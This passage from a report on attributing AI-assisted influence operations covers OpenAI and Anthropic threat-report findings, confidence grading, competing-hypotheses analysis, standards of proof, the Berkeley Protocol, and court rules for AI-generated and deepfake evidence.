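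Such caution can disappear when others repeat a finding. In November, the Ukrainian outlet BlackSeaNews wrote in *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* that, according to the researchers, Politology had conducted the campaign. Anyone relying on a news report of an attribution should check the original wording.

### What OpenAI established about the Burke Institute

OpenAI's evidence about the ChatGPT users who promoted the International Burke Institute is stronger than its evidence about the institute itself. OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia". The users prompted in Russian, used VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues to their nationality.

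The best published evidence connecting these users to the institute is that a Substack account in the institute's name posted replies the users had generated. The users must have controlled that account or supplied text to whoever did. Anyone can open an account in an institute's name, so an investigator should check whether the institute's own website links to this one.

OpenAI's models did not generate the articles on the website, so the company cannot tell from its logs who produced them. One article called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", using a word for traffic light found in Russian and several other Slavic languages. This strongly suggests that someone machine-translated a Slavic text. It is much weaker evidence that the author was in Russia, because the institute says it is based in Israel, which has a large Russian-speaking population.

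OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but said it could not determine their relationship to the users in Russia. The people in Israel may have been partners or employees, or may have known as little as Dark Clark's researchers did.

The institute rejected the accusation, arguing that third parties' use of its name is not in itself evidence of coordination or funding (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). That is true in general, but it does not explain the copied articles. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Brandt) adds that UNICEF, contrary to the institute's website, denied being a partner, and that nobody had signed the institute's statement. These facts are strong evidence that the institute misrepresented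 itself, but they do not show that it is Russian.

Meta removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram after it reviewed information from OpenAI. Meta reported that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting sites. Meta's own records strengthen the finding about the operators, though its investigation was not fully independent because it drew on OpenAI's lead. OpenAI wrote that the institute "appeared" to be the operation's core, a qualification that Quiroz-Gutierrez dropped.

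### Analysis of competing hypotheses

An analyst who starts with a favourite suspect will usually find evidence that fits. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this habit. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations and asks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then tries mainly to disprove explanations, and checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two pieces of evidence that could be wrong.

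Heuer's method does not require numbers, but they make that last check easier. Suppose the newspaper has proved that the public relations firm ran the sixty accounts and considers three possible clients equally likely. The table shows how probable each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis, and how probable each hypothesis is as a result.

| | The ministry | The ruling party | A rival trying to discredit the minister |
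|---|---|---|---|
| The comments praise the minister | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| They repeat an unpublished ministry briefing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A former employee of the firm names the ministry as the client | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| An invoice names the ministry | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| **Probability with all the evidence** | 98% | 1% | Under 1% |
| **Probability without the former employee's evidence** | 60% | 30% | 10% |

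The newspaper gets the probabilities by multiplying the numbers in each column and dividing each product by the sum of all three products. The praise for the minister has no effect, because a rival staging a fake campaign would also have to praise the minister.

Now suppose the newspaper learns that the invoice came from the former employee. If he is lying about the client, he may also have forged the invoice, so it was wrong to multiply his statement and the invoice as if they were independent evidence. Counting only his statement lowers the ministry's probability from 98% to 90%. If the newspaper then learns that he has a grudge against the minister and drops everything he supplied, the probability falls to 60%.

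The list of hypotheses may also be incomplete. The firm might have run the campaign without a client, as a demonstration to win the ministry's business. If this explanation is as likely beforehand as each of the others, and the probability that it would lead to comments repeating the briefing is 0.3, the ministry's probability falls from 60% to 46%.

Writing out a table does not guarantee a better judgement. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced bias towards a preferred explanation, and signs that it might make judgements less consistent. The table's main benefit may be that other people can see the assumptions and challenge them.

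### How confidence differs from probability

A probability expresses how likely a judgement is to be true. A confidence level, usually low, medium or high, grades how well the evidence supports the judgement. High confidence normally requires good information from several independent sources. Medium confidence means the information is credible but incomplete or open to other interpretations. Low confidence means the information is thin, fragmented or hard to verify.

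The newspaper's 98% was a high probability with a weak basis, because most of the evidence came from one person. The newspaper could have reported that the ministry was very likely the client, and added in a separate sentence that its confidence was low because the claim relied on a single source. Conversely, someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can be highly confident that the next toss has a 50% chance of landing heads.

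A directive for US intelligence agencies sets out this distinction. It assigns probability ranges to words, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" 80% to 95%. Under it, analysts should not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Agencies can still disagree about confidence. In January 2017, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency all judged that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in that judgement, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

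OpenAI's "very likely" and Anthropic's "high confidence" are therefore different kinds of statement, and neither can be converted into the other. OpenAI also might not use the US government's percentages.

### Comparing Anthropic's grades

Anthropic gave different grades to different claims in its September 2026 report. The table compares four of them.

| Claim | Grade | Evidence for it | What would strengthen it |
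|---|---|---|---|
| UAE officials had a link to a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | High confidence | Files naming senior officials as recipients; the operator's funding of the social media network | An official's order or payment |
| A contractor produced briefings on dissidents for Chinese government clients | Medium confidence | Daily briefings in official language that advised action only a state could take | A contract or staff record |
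| A contractor tried to recruit informants in Syria for Chinese state security | Low confidence | Draft bids and brochures for government clients | A contract for the Syrian work |
| The Awami League directed fake news in Bangladesh | No proof | Content that always favoured the party | Messages from party officials, or payments |

The UAE case has the most specific evidence. The operator managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with an instruction that neither speech should mention the UAE. An internal report described the network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset". The operation is much harder to explain as the work of a private enthusiast given this evidence, the money and the named recipients, though the operator could still have been a contractor seeking the officials' business. In its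 heading, Anthropic calls the operation "UAE-directed", which is a stronger claim than the one it graded, that the operation was linked to officials.

In the two Chinese cases, it is unclear whether the operator was a contractor or a state body. Official language and a daily schedule fit both. The bids and brochures in the Syrian case point to a company selling its services. But the operator also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, and Anthropic notes that using those relatives as leverage would require help from Chinese domestic security. That could mean a state body ran the operation itself, so low confidence seems right.

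Confidence levels can also differ between claims in a single case. Anthropic had only medium confidence that a contractor wrote the briefings on dissidents, but high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same operator, partly because the groups shared infrastructure. Anyone who quotes the higher confidence level should say which claim it applies to.

In the Awami League case, Anthropic had evidence of the operator's political sympathies but not of contact with the party. The evidence of a link was stronger in a case involving the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. At least four of the people involved worked for official media outlets of the group's political wing, and the operators had a committee that approved content. Anthropic thought central direction was likely but could not verify how much control the leadership had.

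### Clues that AI has weakened

Language mistakes used to be a common clue to an operator's nationality. Suppose 80% of English websites run from Russia once contained telltale errors, compared with 10% of similar sites run by native speakers. An error-free site was then evidence against a Russian operator, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.22 (0.20 / 0.90). If AI translation has cut the Russian sites' rate to 10%, the ratio is 1, and investigators can no longer use flawless English as evidence of who wrote a site.

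Operators still make language mistakes when they write without a good model. A Telegram channel connected to the Burke Institute case posed as an American outlet, but its description promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The developer can see the language of the prompts, which may be Russian even when the published text is perfect German. Because of AI, some of the best language evidence that used to be public is now visible only to the developer.

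An operation's technical skill has also become a poorer clue to who is behind it. Anthropic writes, based on its hacking cases, that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal". In one case, a group in Changsha, China, that included at least two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. In another, a single French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 European political organisations and related targets. A few years earlier, analysts might have taken either case for the work of a well-funded state team.

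That finding applies less to costs that AI cannot remove. Dark Clark paid researchers in Latin America, and the radio operation in the Central African Republic had a station and staff. Someone had to provide the money, so tracing it remains useful.

### False flags, hired firms and motive

A false flag falsely implicates another party, while a front such as the Social Research Center may only hide the sponsor. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained a hidden header matching one in software from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the header described an older programming tool than the one the attackers used, so someone must have copied it. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

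An investigator can ask how hard each clue would be to fake. With a language model, anyone can imitate another group's slogans or typical grammatical errors within minutes. Two years of salary payments or an account's login history on a platform's own servers would be far harder to fake. Clues that are easy to fake should therefore count for less, especially when they all point to an obvious suspect.

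When a sponsor hires a firm to run a campaign, identifying the firm does not identify the sponsor, even if no one has planted false evidence. In 2024, KQED reported that OpenAI and Meta had traced one campaign to Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The firm's location did not show who had hired it. The New York Times later reported, citing officials and documents, that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign for about $2 million. The ministry denied this. Naming the sponsor required evidence about the contract, which the firm's posts could not provide.

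The same distinction applies to individual workers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a fake job applicant scheme whose core operators recruited contractors abroad, including people in North America who ran laptops for them. An investigator who located one of those laptops would have found a contractor but not the people in charge. In the Iranian operation OpenAI exposed alongside Dark Clark, the users wrote in Persian and pitched articles under seven false names. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm but could not identify the firm or a client.

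Investigators often try to fill this gap by asking who benefits. In Bangladesh, some of the fake news that favoured the Awami League also suited Indian interests, so the question has at least two answers, and Anthropic found no evidence for either. A politician can also benefit from the work of supporters, contractors or opportunists they have never heard of.

Timing can be just as misleading. In February 1998, intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Officials suspected Iraq, which had an obvious motive. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had guided them.

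### When an attribution changes

Companies have also named the wrong country for an influence operation. In October 2018, Twitter released posts from 3,841 accounts that it had connected to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts. Early in 2019, it said it had misidentified 228 of them, about 6%, and that further investigation pointed to Venezuela. Any classifier trained on the original collection had therefore been trained with some Venezuelan accounts labelled as Russian.

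Twitter could correct the error because it kept investigating after publishing. Researchers who had saved the original files needed to know about the change, so a correction should list the affected accounts and go to everyone who received the data.

Later evidence can also extend an attribution. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an operation it called "A2Z". A year later, Anthropic published a report on an operation that had used Claude, and OpenAI used details from that report to link both operations to the same actor, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains. Neither company could easily have made the connection from its own records.

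Sometimes the evidence is too weak to attribute two cases to the same actor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* compares two China-linked operations whose accounts had both shared images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, taking drugs. OpenAI called the evidence "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". If it had merged the two, analysts would have used the habits of both to identify the supposed single actor in future cases, and could have misattributed those too.

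An attribution should include a date and state what evidence would change it. For Dark Clark, a payment from Politology to the operators would greatly strengthen the suspected link between them. A contract showing that the operators worked for a competitor would weaken it, even if every ChatGPT prompt that OpenAI quoted was genuine.

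## Meeting the standard of proof for sanctions, courts and public reports

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence for an attribution must be before a given body may act on it. It tends to rise with the harm a mistake would do. A court usually needs stronger evidence to imprison someone than a company needs to ban an account, because years lost in prison can't be restored the way an account can.

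A short calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that an accusation is true, W the harm of acting against an innocent party, and M the harm of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting if (1 − p) × W is smaller than p × M, which gives the threshold

p > W / (W + M)

If punishing an innocent party and letting a guilty one go are equally harmful, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability of guilt. The jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. If wrongly banning an account does a quarter of the harm of leaving an operation online, the threshold is 20%. Courts do not calculate thresholds this way, and most refuse to put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt".

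### Six uses of the same finding

| Use | Who decides | Standard of proof | What may stay secret | How the accused can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Company staff | Set by the company, often unpublished | Nearly everything | Appeal to the company |
| Public report | Editor or company | Editorial judgement, within defamation law | Sources and unpublished material | Reply before publication; sue for defamation |
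| Sanctions | Government; in the EU, member states together | US: reason to believe. EU: a sufficiently solid factual basis | Classified evidence, which a judge may see alone | Ask for removal from the list; sue |
| Civil claim | Judge or jury | More likely than not | Trade secrets, under a court order | Demand documents; question witnesses; call experts |
| Criminal trial | Judge or jury | Beyond reasonable doubt | Some sources and methods, if the trial stays fair | As in a civil claim, with stronger rights |
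| Claim that a state broke international law | An international court, if it has jurisdiction | Higher for graver charges | Security documents, though judges may draw conclusions from a refusal | Written and oral argument; contest jurisdiction |

The intended use also determines which claims need proof. In the invented case of the energy minister, X could close the sixty accounts once it had shown that they were fake and coordinated, even if it did not know who ran them. A government that wanted to sanction the public relations firm would have to link the firm to the accounts, but would not need to identify the client.

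If the newspaper named the ministry and the minister sued, the outcome could depend on the country where the case was heard. In England, the newspaper would have to prove that its accusation was substantially true or rely on another defence, such as public interest. In the United States, the minister would have to prove that the accusation was false and that the newspaper knew this or recklessly ignored the risk.

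Civil courts can accept a chain of claims that is probably false as a whole, because judges usually ask whether each element is more likely than not. If the links from account to employee, employee to firm, and firm to ministry each had a 70% probability given the links before it, each would meet that standard, but the whole chain would have a probability of only 34% (0.7³).

### Sanctions on an AI-assisted network

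In December 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and its director. The Treasury said Russian military intelligence had helped pay for a server that hosted generative AI tools and for a network of at least 100 websites. It published these findings without the supporting documents or logs, so outsiders could check the websites but not the payments.

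American judges defer heavily to the government in sanctions cases and can read classified evidence that the sanctioned party never sees. European courts have been more demanding. In *Kadi*, a terrorism case decided in 2013, the EU's highest court required the authorities to substantiate at least one sufficient reason for a listing. Some of the allegations were too vague to answer, and the court found that the authorities had produced no evidence for the others, so the listing failed. An EU listing that relied only on a developer's statement that an account was "linked to" an agency could face the same objection.

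### When a state is responsible

To hold a state responsible under international law, an accuser must show that the conduct counts as the state's and that it broke an obligation. If ministry employees ran the sixty accounts as part of their work, their conduct would count as the state's even if they exceeded their orders. If a private firm ran them, the accuser would generally have to show that the state instructed, directed or controlled that particular conduct, so a contract for general publicity would not be enough.

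The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, applied a strict version of this test in 1986. It found that the United States had armed and financed the Nicaraguan contras and given them a manual on psychological operations. It did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened. By the same reasoning, proof that a government gave a militia an AI targeting tool would not be enough to attribute every strike to the government, although supplying the tool might break another rule.

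The second requirement is especially hard to meet for influence operations. International law prohibits coercive intervention in another state's affairs, but states disagree about when propaganda becomes coercive, so an accuser could prove who ran a network and still fail to prove a breach.

### The Berkeley Protocol

Investigators seldom know at the start whether their evidence will be used for sanctions, in court or in a public report, so it is safest to collect it as if for a court. The main guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), which the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the law school of the University of California, Berkeley. An explainer, *Berkeley Protocol* (2025), lists the protocol's six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis.

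The Protocol is guidance, and following it does not guarantee that a court will admit the evidence. OHCHR notes that lawyers must typically establish an item's authenticity and its chain of custody, a record of who held the item, when, and what they did with it. According to AFCEA's *The Berkeley Protocol*, investigators should also identify the type of investigation and its goal, such as criminal proceedings. A prosecutor will need a witness who can explain every copy of a file, which a reporter who wants only to warn readers may not need.

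According to its summary, the United Nations' *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* also covers investigators' digital, physical and psychosocial safety. In practice, this means separating research accounts from personal ones, planning for retaliation and limiting exposure to violent images.

### One deleted post, from collection to report

Suppose one of the sixty accounts posts a photograph of an electricity bill, says it belongs to a family that pays less because of the minister, and deletes the post two days later.

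During the online inquiry, the reporter records each search as she makes it, noting the date, platform, search terms and account she used. She also records searches that found nothing, because a defence lawyer may ask whether she ignored posts that pointed to a different conclusion. In the preliminary assessment, she judges that the post is relevant, that she can lawfully save it, and that the account holder may soon remove it.

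She then collects the post's full address, the account's permanent ID number, the page's source code, an image of the whole page, the replies, and the photograph as a separate file. A screenshot alone would miss most of this. She also notes the software she used and the time, in a standard time zone.

To preserve the files, she computes a cryptographic hash of each one. A common method, SHA-256, produces one of 2²⁵⁶ values, so two different files have about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of having the same hash by accident. She sends the hashes to an outside timestamping service, which signs them with the date. She stores the originals where nobody can overwrite them. She and her colleagues work only on copies, and anyone who handles an original signs the custody log.

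A week later, a colleague finds that his copy of the photograph has a different hash because he received it through a messaging app that compressed it. The mismatch shows that the files differ but doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. The reporter hashes the stored original again, gets the same value as before, and has him repeat his analysis on an exact copy.

The hash cannot prove that the post was ever on X, because a dishonest reporter could hash an invented page. Verification therefore requires evidence the reporter does not control, such as a copy in a public web archive, other users' replies, or X's own records. She also examines the account, the file's metadata and the content of the picture. The bill shows a tariff that ended the year before, so it cannot support the claim about the minister.

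She compares the post with others from the sixty accounts. She can report that the account displayed this picture at a stated time and that the bill was out of date, but the post does not show who ran the account. She blurs the customer's address before publishing, but keeps the unaltered file.

### How American courts test machine-made findings

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers an item needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what they claim. Testimony from a witness who recognises it is usually enough. Since 2017, a qualified person has also been able to certify in writing that a copy's hash matches the original's, which often removes the need for a live witness on that point.

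Rule 702 sets a harder test for experts. The side calling the expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges have also considered whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether there are standards for its use, and whether experts in the field accept it.

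A genuine printout from an unreliable detector could pass Rule 901 and fail Rule 702. But Rule 702 does not clearly apply if a party offers AI output without an expert. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, and its proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert.

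The committee received testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert. Supporters of an absolute requirement wanted a witness who could be questioned, while opponents argued that unbiased validation tests could show reliability just as well. The revised draft ordinarily requires an expert but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

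A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with alleged deepfakes. A party alleging a deepfake would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, proposed eight facts that could support such an allegation. Most concern the file's history, such as missing metadata or a gap in the chain of custody, rather than how it looks or sounds.

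Neither draft was in force in early December 2026. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee decided in May not to advance Rule 707, and that the body above it sent the rule back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away. The committee has not approved Rule 901(c) even for public comment. It heard from technical experts on 15 October, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

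One reason for waiting is that few judges have encountered alleged deepfakes. In a survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 respondents (1.6%) reported a challenge to an item as a deepfake. But as Brinsa points out, the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recording had led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the public record does not show whether AI produced the recording.

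*Deepfakes in Court*, which concerns national security cases, argues that judges can manage under the existing rules if they learn how deepfake evidence differs from other evidence. Other scholars doubt that training will be enough. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents a paper arguing that the rules assume people can distinguish genuine from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they cannot. People's poor results in detection studies support that concern.

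### Canada and the international courts

Ontario is considering stricter rules for civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that when a party acknowledges that its evidence is AI-generated, the draft would let a court require the party to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to provide evidence of its reliability. If a party did not disclose that an item was AI-generated and the court found that it was, the court would presume the item inadmissible. The drafters had sent the rules to the province's attorney general and expected a revised text in November 2026.

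Prompts caused the most difficulty because they can distort an answer but may also reveal a lawyer's strategy. The draft lets the judge decide whether a party must disclose its prompts, and the judge may exclude the evidence if the party withholds them. A newspaper that used a chatbot to sort 20,000 posts should therefore keep its prompts.

Criminal courts in Canada apply existing law to claims that evidence is a deepfake. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance that judges should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

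The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, has no equivalent of Rule 702. Its judges weigh an item's relevance and value as evidence against any unfairness it would cause. The court's technical protocol requires metadata including the source's identity and a chronological chain of custody, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*.

The ICC's standard of proof rises as a case progresses. Judges need reasonable grounds to believe that a suspect committed a crime to issue an arrest warrant, substantial grounds to send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. In 2017, they issued a warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli based partly on social media videos of killings. He died before any trial, so the defence never tested the videos in court. The UN mission found "grounds to believe" that the Minab school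 strike was a war crime, which is not a finding of guilt either.

At the ICJ, charges of exceptional gravity such as genocide require "fully conclusive" evidence. The judges treat press reports cautiously, especially if many repeat one source, and give particular weight to officials' statements against their own interests. They can also infer more from indirect evidence when the accused state controls the place where the direct evidence would be. An accuser might argue that this should also apply when an army controls its targeting logs, but the judges would still need other facts that supported the same conclusion.

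### Detector scores, fingerprints, watermarks and logs

Suppose the public relations firm sues the newspaper, and the newspaper offers four kinds of technical evidence. The table shows how well each would withstand questioning.

| Evidence | Known error rate | Disclosed method | Who can answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector score | Measurable with matched human and AI texts | Often secret, but outsiders can test the product | The tester or the detector's developer |
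| Fingerprint match | Known only for the models compared | Open if the investigator shares the classifier and samples | The investigator |
| Watermark result | Measurable for chance matches, not for forgery | The key is secret, and access to text detectors is restricted | The model's developer |
| Log extract | No general rate; the main risks are selection and a wrongly identified user | Usually only the entries the company chose | The employee who keeps the records and the investigator |

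In its draft note on Rule 707, the committee asks whether a system's training data represent the people in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions. A detector tested on long English essays would do badly on both questions if the disputed comments were short and in Kazakh. Testing it on matched controls would address much of this objection. The note also allows for a system that nobody can fully explain, if an expert can describe how it was trained and if validation studies show a low error rate, so opacity alone need not rule out a neural network.

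The firm's lawyer would ask the fingerprint expert which models were missing from the comparison. The expert might honestly answer that the text resembles GPT's output more than that of four other named models. A court could admit that statement, but the test would not support the claim that ChatGPT wrote the text.

To check the watermark evidence, the lawyer would want to run the detector on other texts by the firm's staff. If the developer refused, a judge could appoint a neutral expert to run it under a confidentiality order. The expert would also need to test unmarked texts of the same kind.

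A complete log would be the strongest of the four if it showed that the firm's account produced the exact comments before anyone posted them. The newspaper's lawyers should ask for the whole conversation, the login and payment records, the rule the company used to select entries, and hashes from the date it preserved them. An employee may be able to certify that the system recorded a prompt automatically, but the company's conclusion that the firm was responsible is an opinion and needs a witness who can defend it.

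In an American criminal trial, that witness may have to be the person who did the analysis. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that an expert could not explain an opinion by repeating an absent analyst's statements if the analyst had made them for use in a prosecution. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on such statements without repeating them. A published threat-intelligence report could be inadmissible as proof even if it gives prosecutors a good lead.

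### What courts have accepted and rejected

No published judgment appears to have relied on a model fingerprint or a text watermark to attribute an influence operation. The existing cases relied mostly on other evidence.

In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced the seizure of two domains and a search of 968 X accounts linked to a Russian bot farm that used AI-assisted software. Many of the accounts used email addresses at the two domains, so the link came from infrastructure rather than the style of the posts. A warrant requires only probable cause, and no defendant was present to challenge the evidence.

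The fake Biden robocall of January 2024 shows how the same facts can lead to different results before a regulator and a jury. A cloned voice told thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the presidential primary. Pindrop, a voice security company, concluded that the audio was probably made with ElevenLabs tools, and ElevenLabs then suspended an account. The political consultant Steve Kramer admitted commissioning the call. The federal communications regulator fined him $6 million for disguising the caller's number, but a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Because he admitted his role, the trial did not test the voice analysis.

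A New Hampshire jury also acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in September 2026. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) calls the case the state's first deepfake prosecution and connects the verdict to the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated. Jurors do not have to give reasons, so the verdict alone cannot show that this difficulty led to the acquittal.

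Courts have been sceptical of unsupported claims that evidence is fake. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which police could not find the device that recorded a video of sexual abuse or trace the file's history. The Iowa Supreme Court still upheld the video's admission, because the victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence had cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video.

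Courts have also rejected AI output that nobody had shown to be reliable. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in Washington state, the defence offered a phone video it had sharpened with AI software. The judge excluded it because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, which added detail the camera had not recorded. The same objection would apply if an investigator used AI to sharpen a blurred face and then ran face recognition on the result.

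### Publish the evidence first, or protect the source

Governments and companies often accuse someone without publishing their best evidence. The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argued in 2020 that international law should require states to give enough evidence for others to check their accusations when they publicly attribute a cyberattack. Publishing the evidence lets outsiders find mistakes, as they did with the "Stop News" partnerships, and gives the accused something specific to answer. It also makes it harder for a government to invent a foreign enemy.

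Governments reply that they can lose a source by disclosing evidence. In 2018, the UK's attorney general said that no international law obliges a state to reveal the information behind an attribution. A UN group of government experts had agreed in 2015 only that accusations against states "should be substantiated", without saying to whom.

After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the FBI blamed North Korea but withheld some evidence to protect its sources, and several security researchers doubted the finding. The New York Times later reported that American intelligence had already penetrated North Korean networks. Disclosing that access at the start might have convinced the doubters, but it would also have alerted North Korea to the intrusion.

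Disclosure can also help operators evade detection. The No Bell operator's request to avoid em-dashes suggests that at least some operators follow public advice about how to spot AI text. But once a platform has removed a network, its operators know which accounts and domains the platform found, so publishing a list tells them little. Describing the rare habit that exposed the network would tell them much more. Investigators can therefore often publish the evidence for a finding and withhold the method that led them to it, if the evidence is strong enough by itself.

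When evidence cannot be made public, trusted outsiders can review it in confidence. In 2017, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed an international consortium of technical experts and academics, without governments as members, to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings. A similar body could inspect an AI developer's logs under a confidentiality agreement. It would need access to evidence against the company's conclusion, because reviewers who see only what the company selects can confirm little about whether that conclusion is correct.

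Courts also make compromises between secrecy and a fair defence. American judges can let prosecutors replace classified documents with a summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. In some British cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and challenges it for the accused, but generally cannot discuss it with them afterwards. The advocate may therefore miss an explanation that only the accused could give, such as that a colleague had borrowed their laptop at 9 p.m., when a log shows someone using the account.

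An investigator who must keep an evidence file secret for now can publish its hash on the day of the accusation. Releasing the file later would prove that it existed that day and had not changed since. Until then, the accused cannot respond to the evidence, so the hash cannot justify a punishment.
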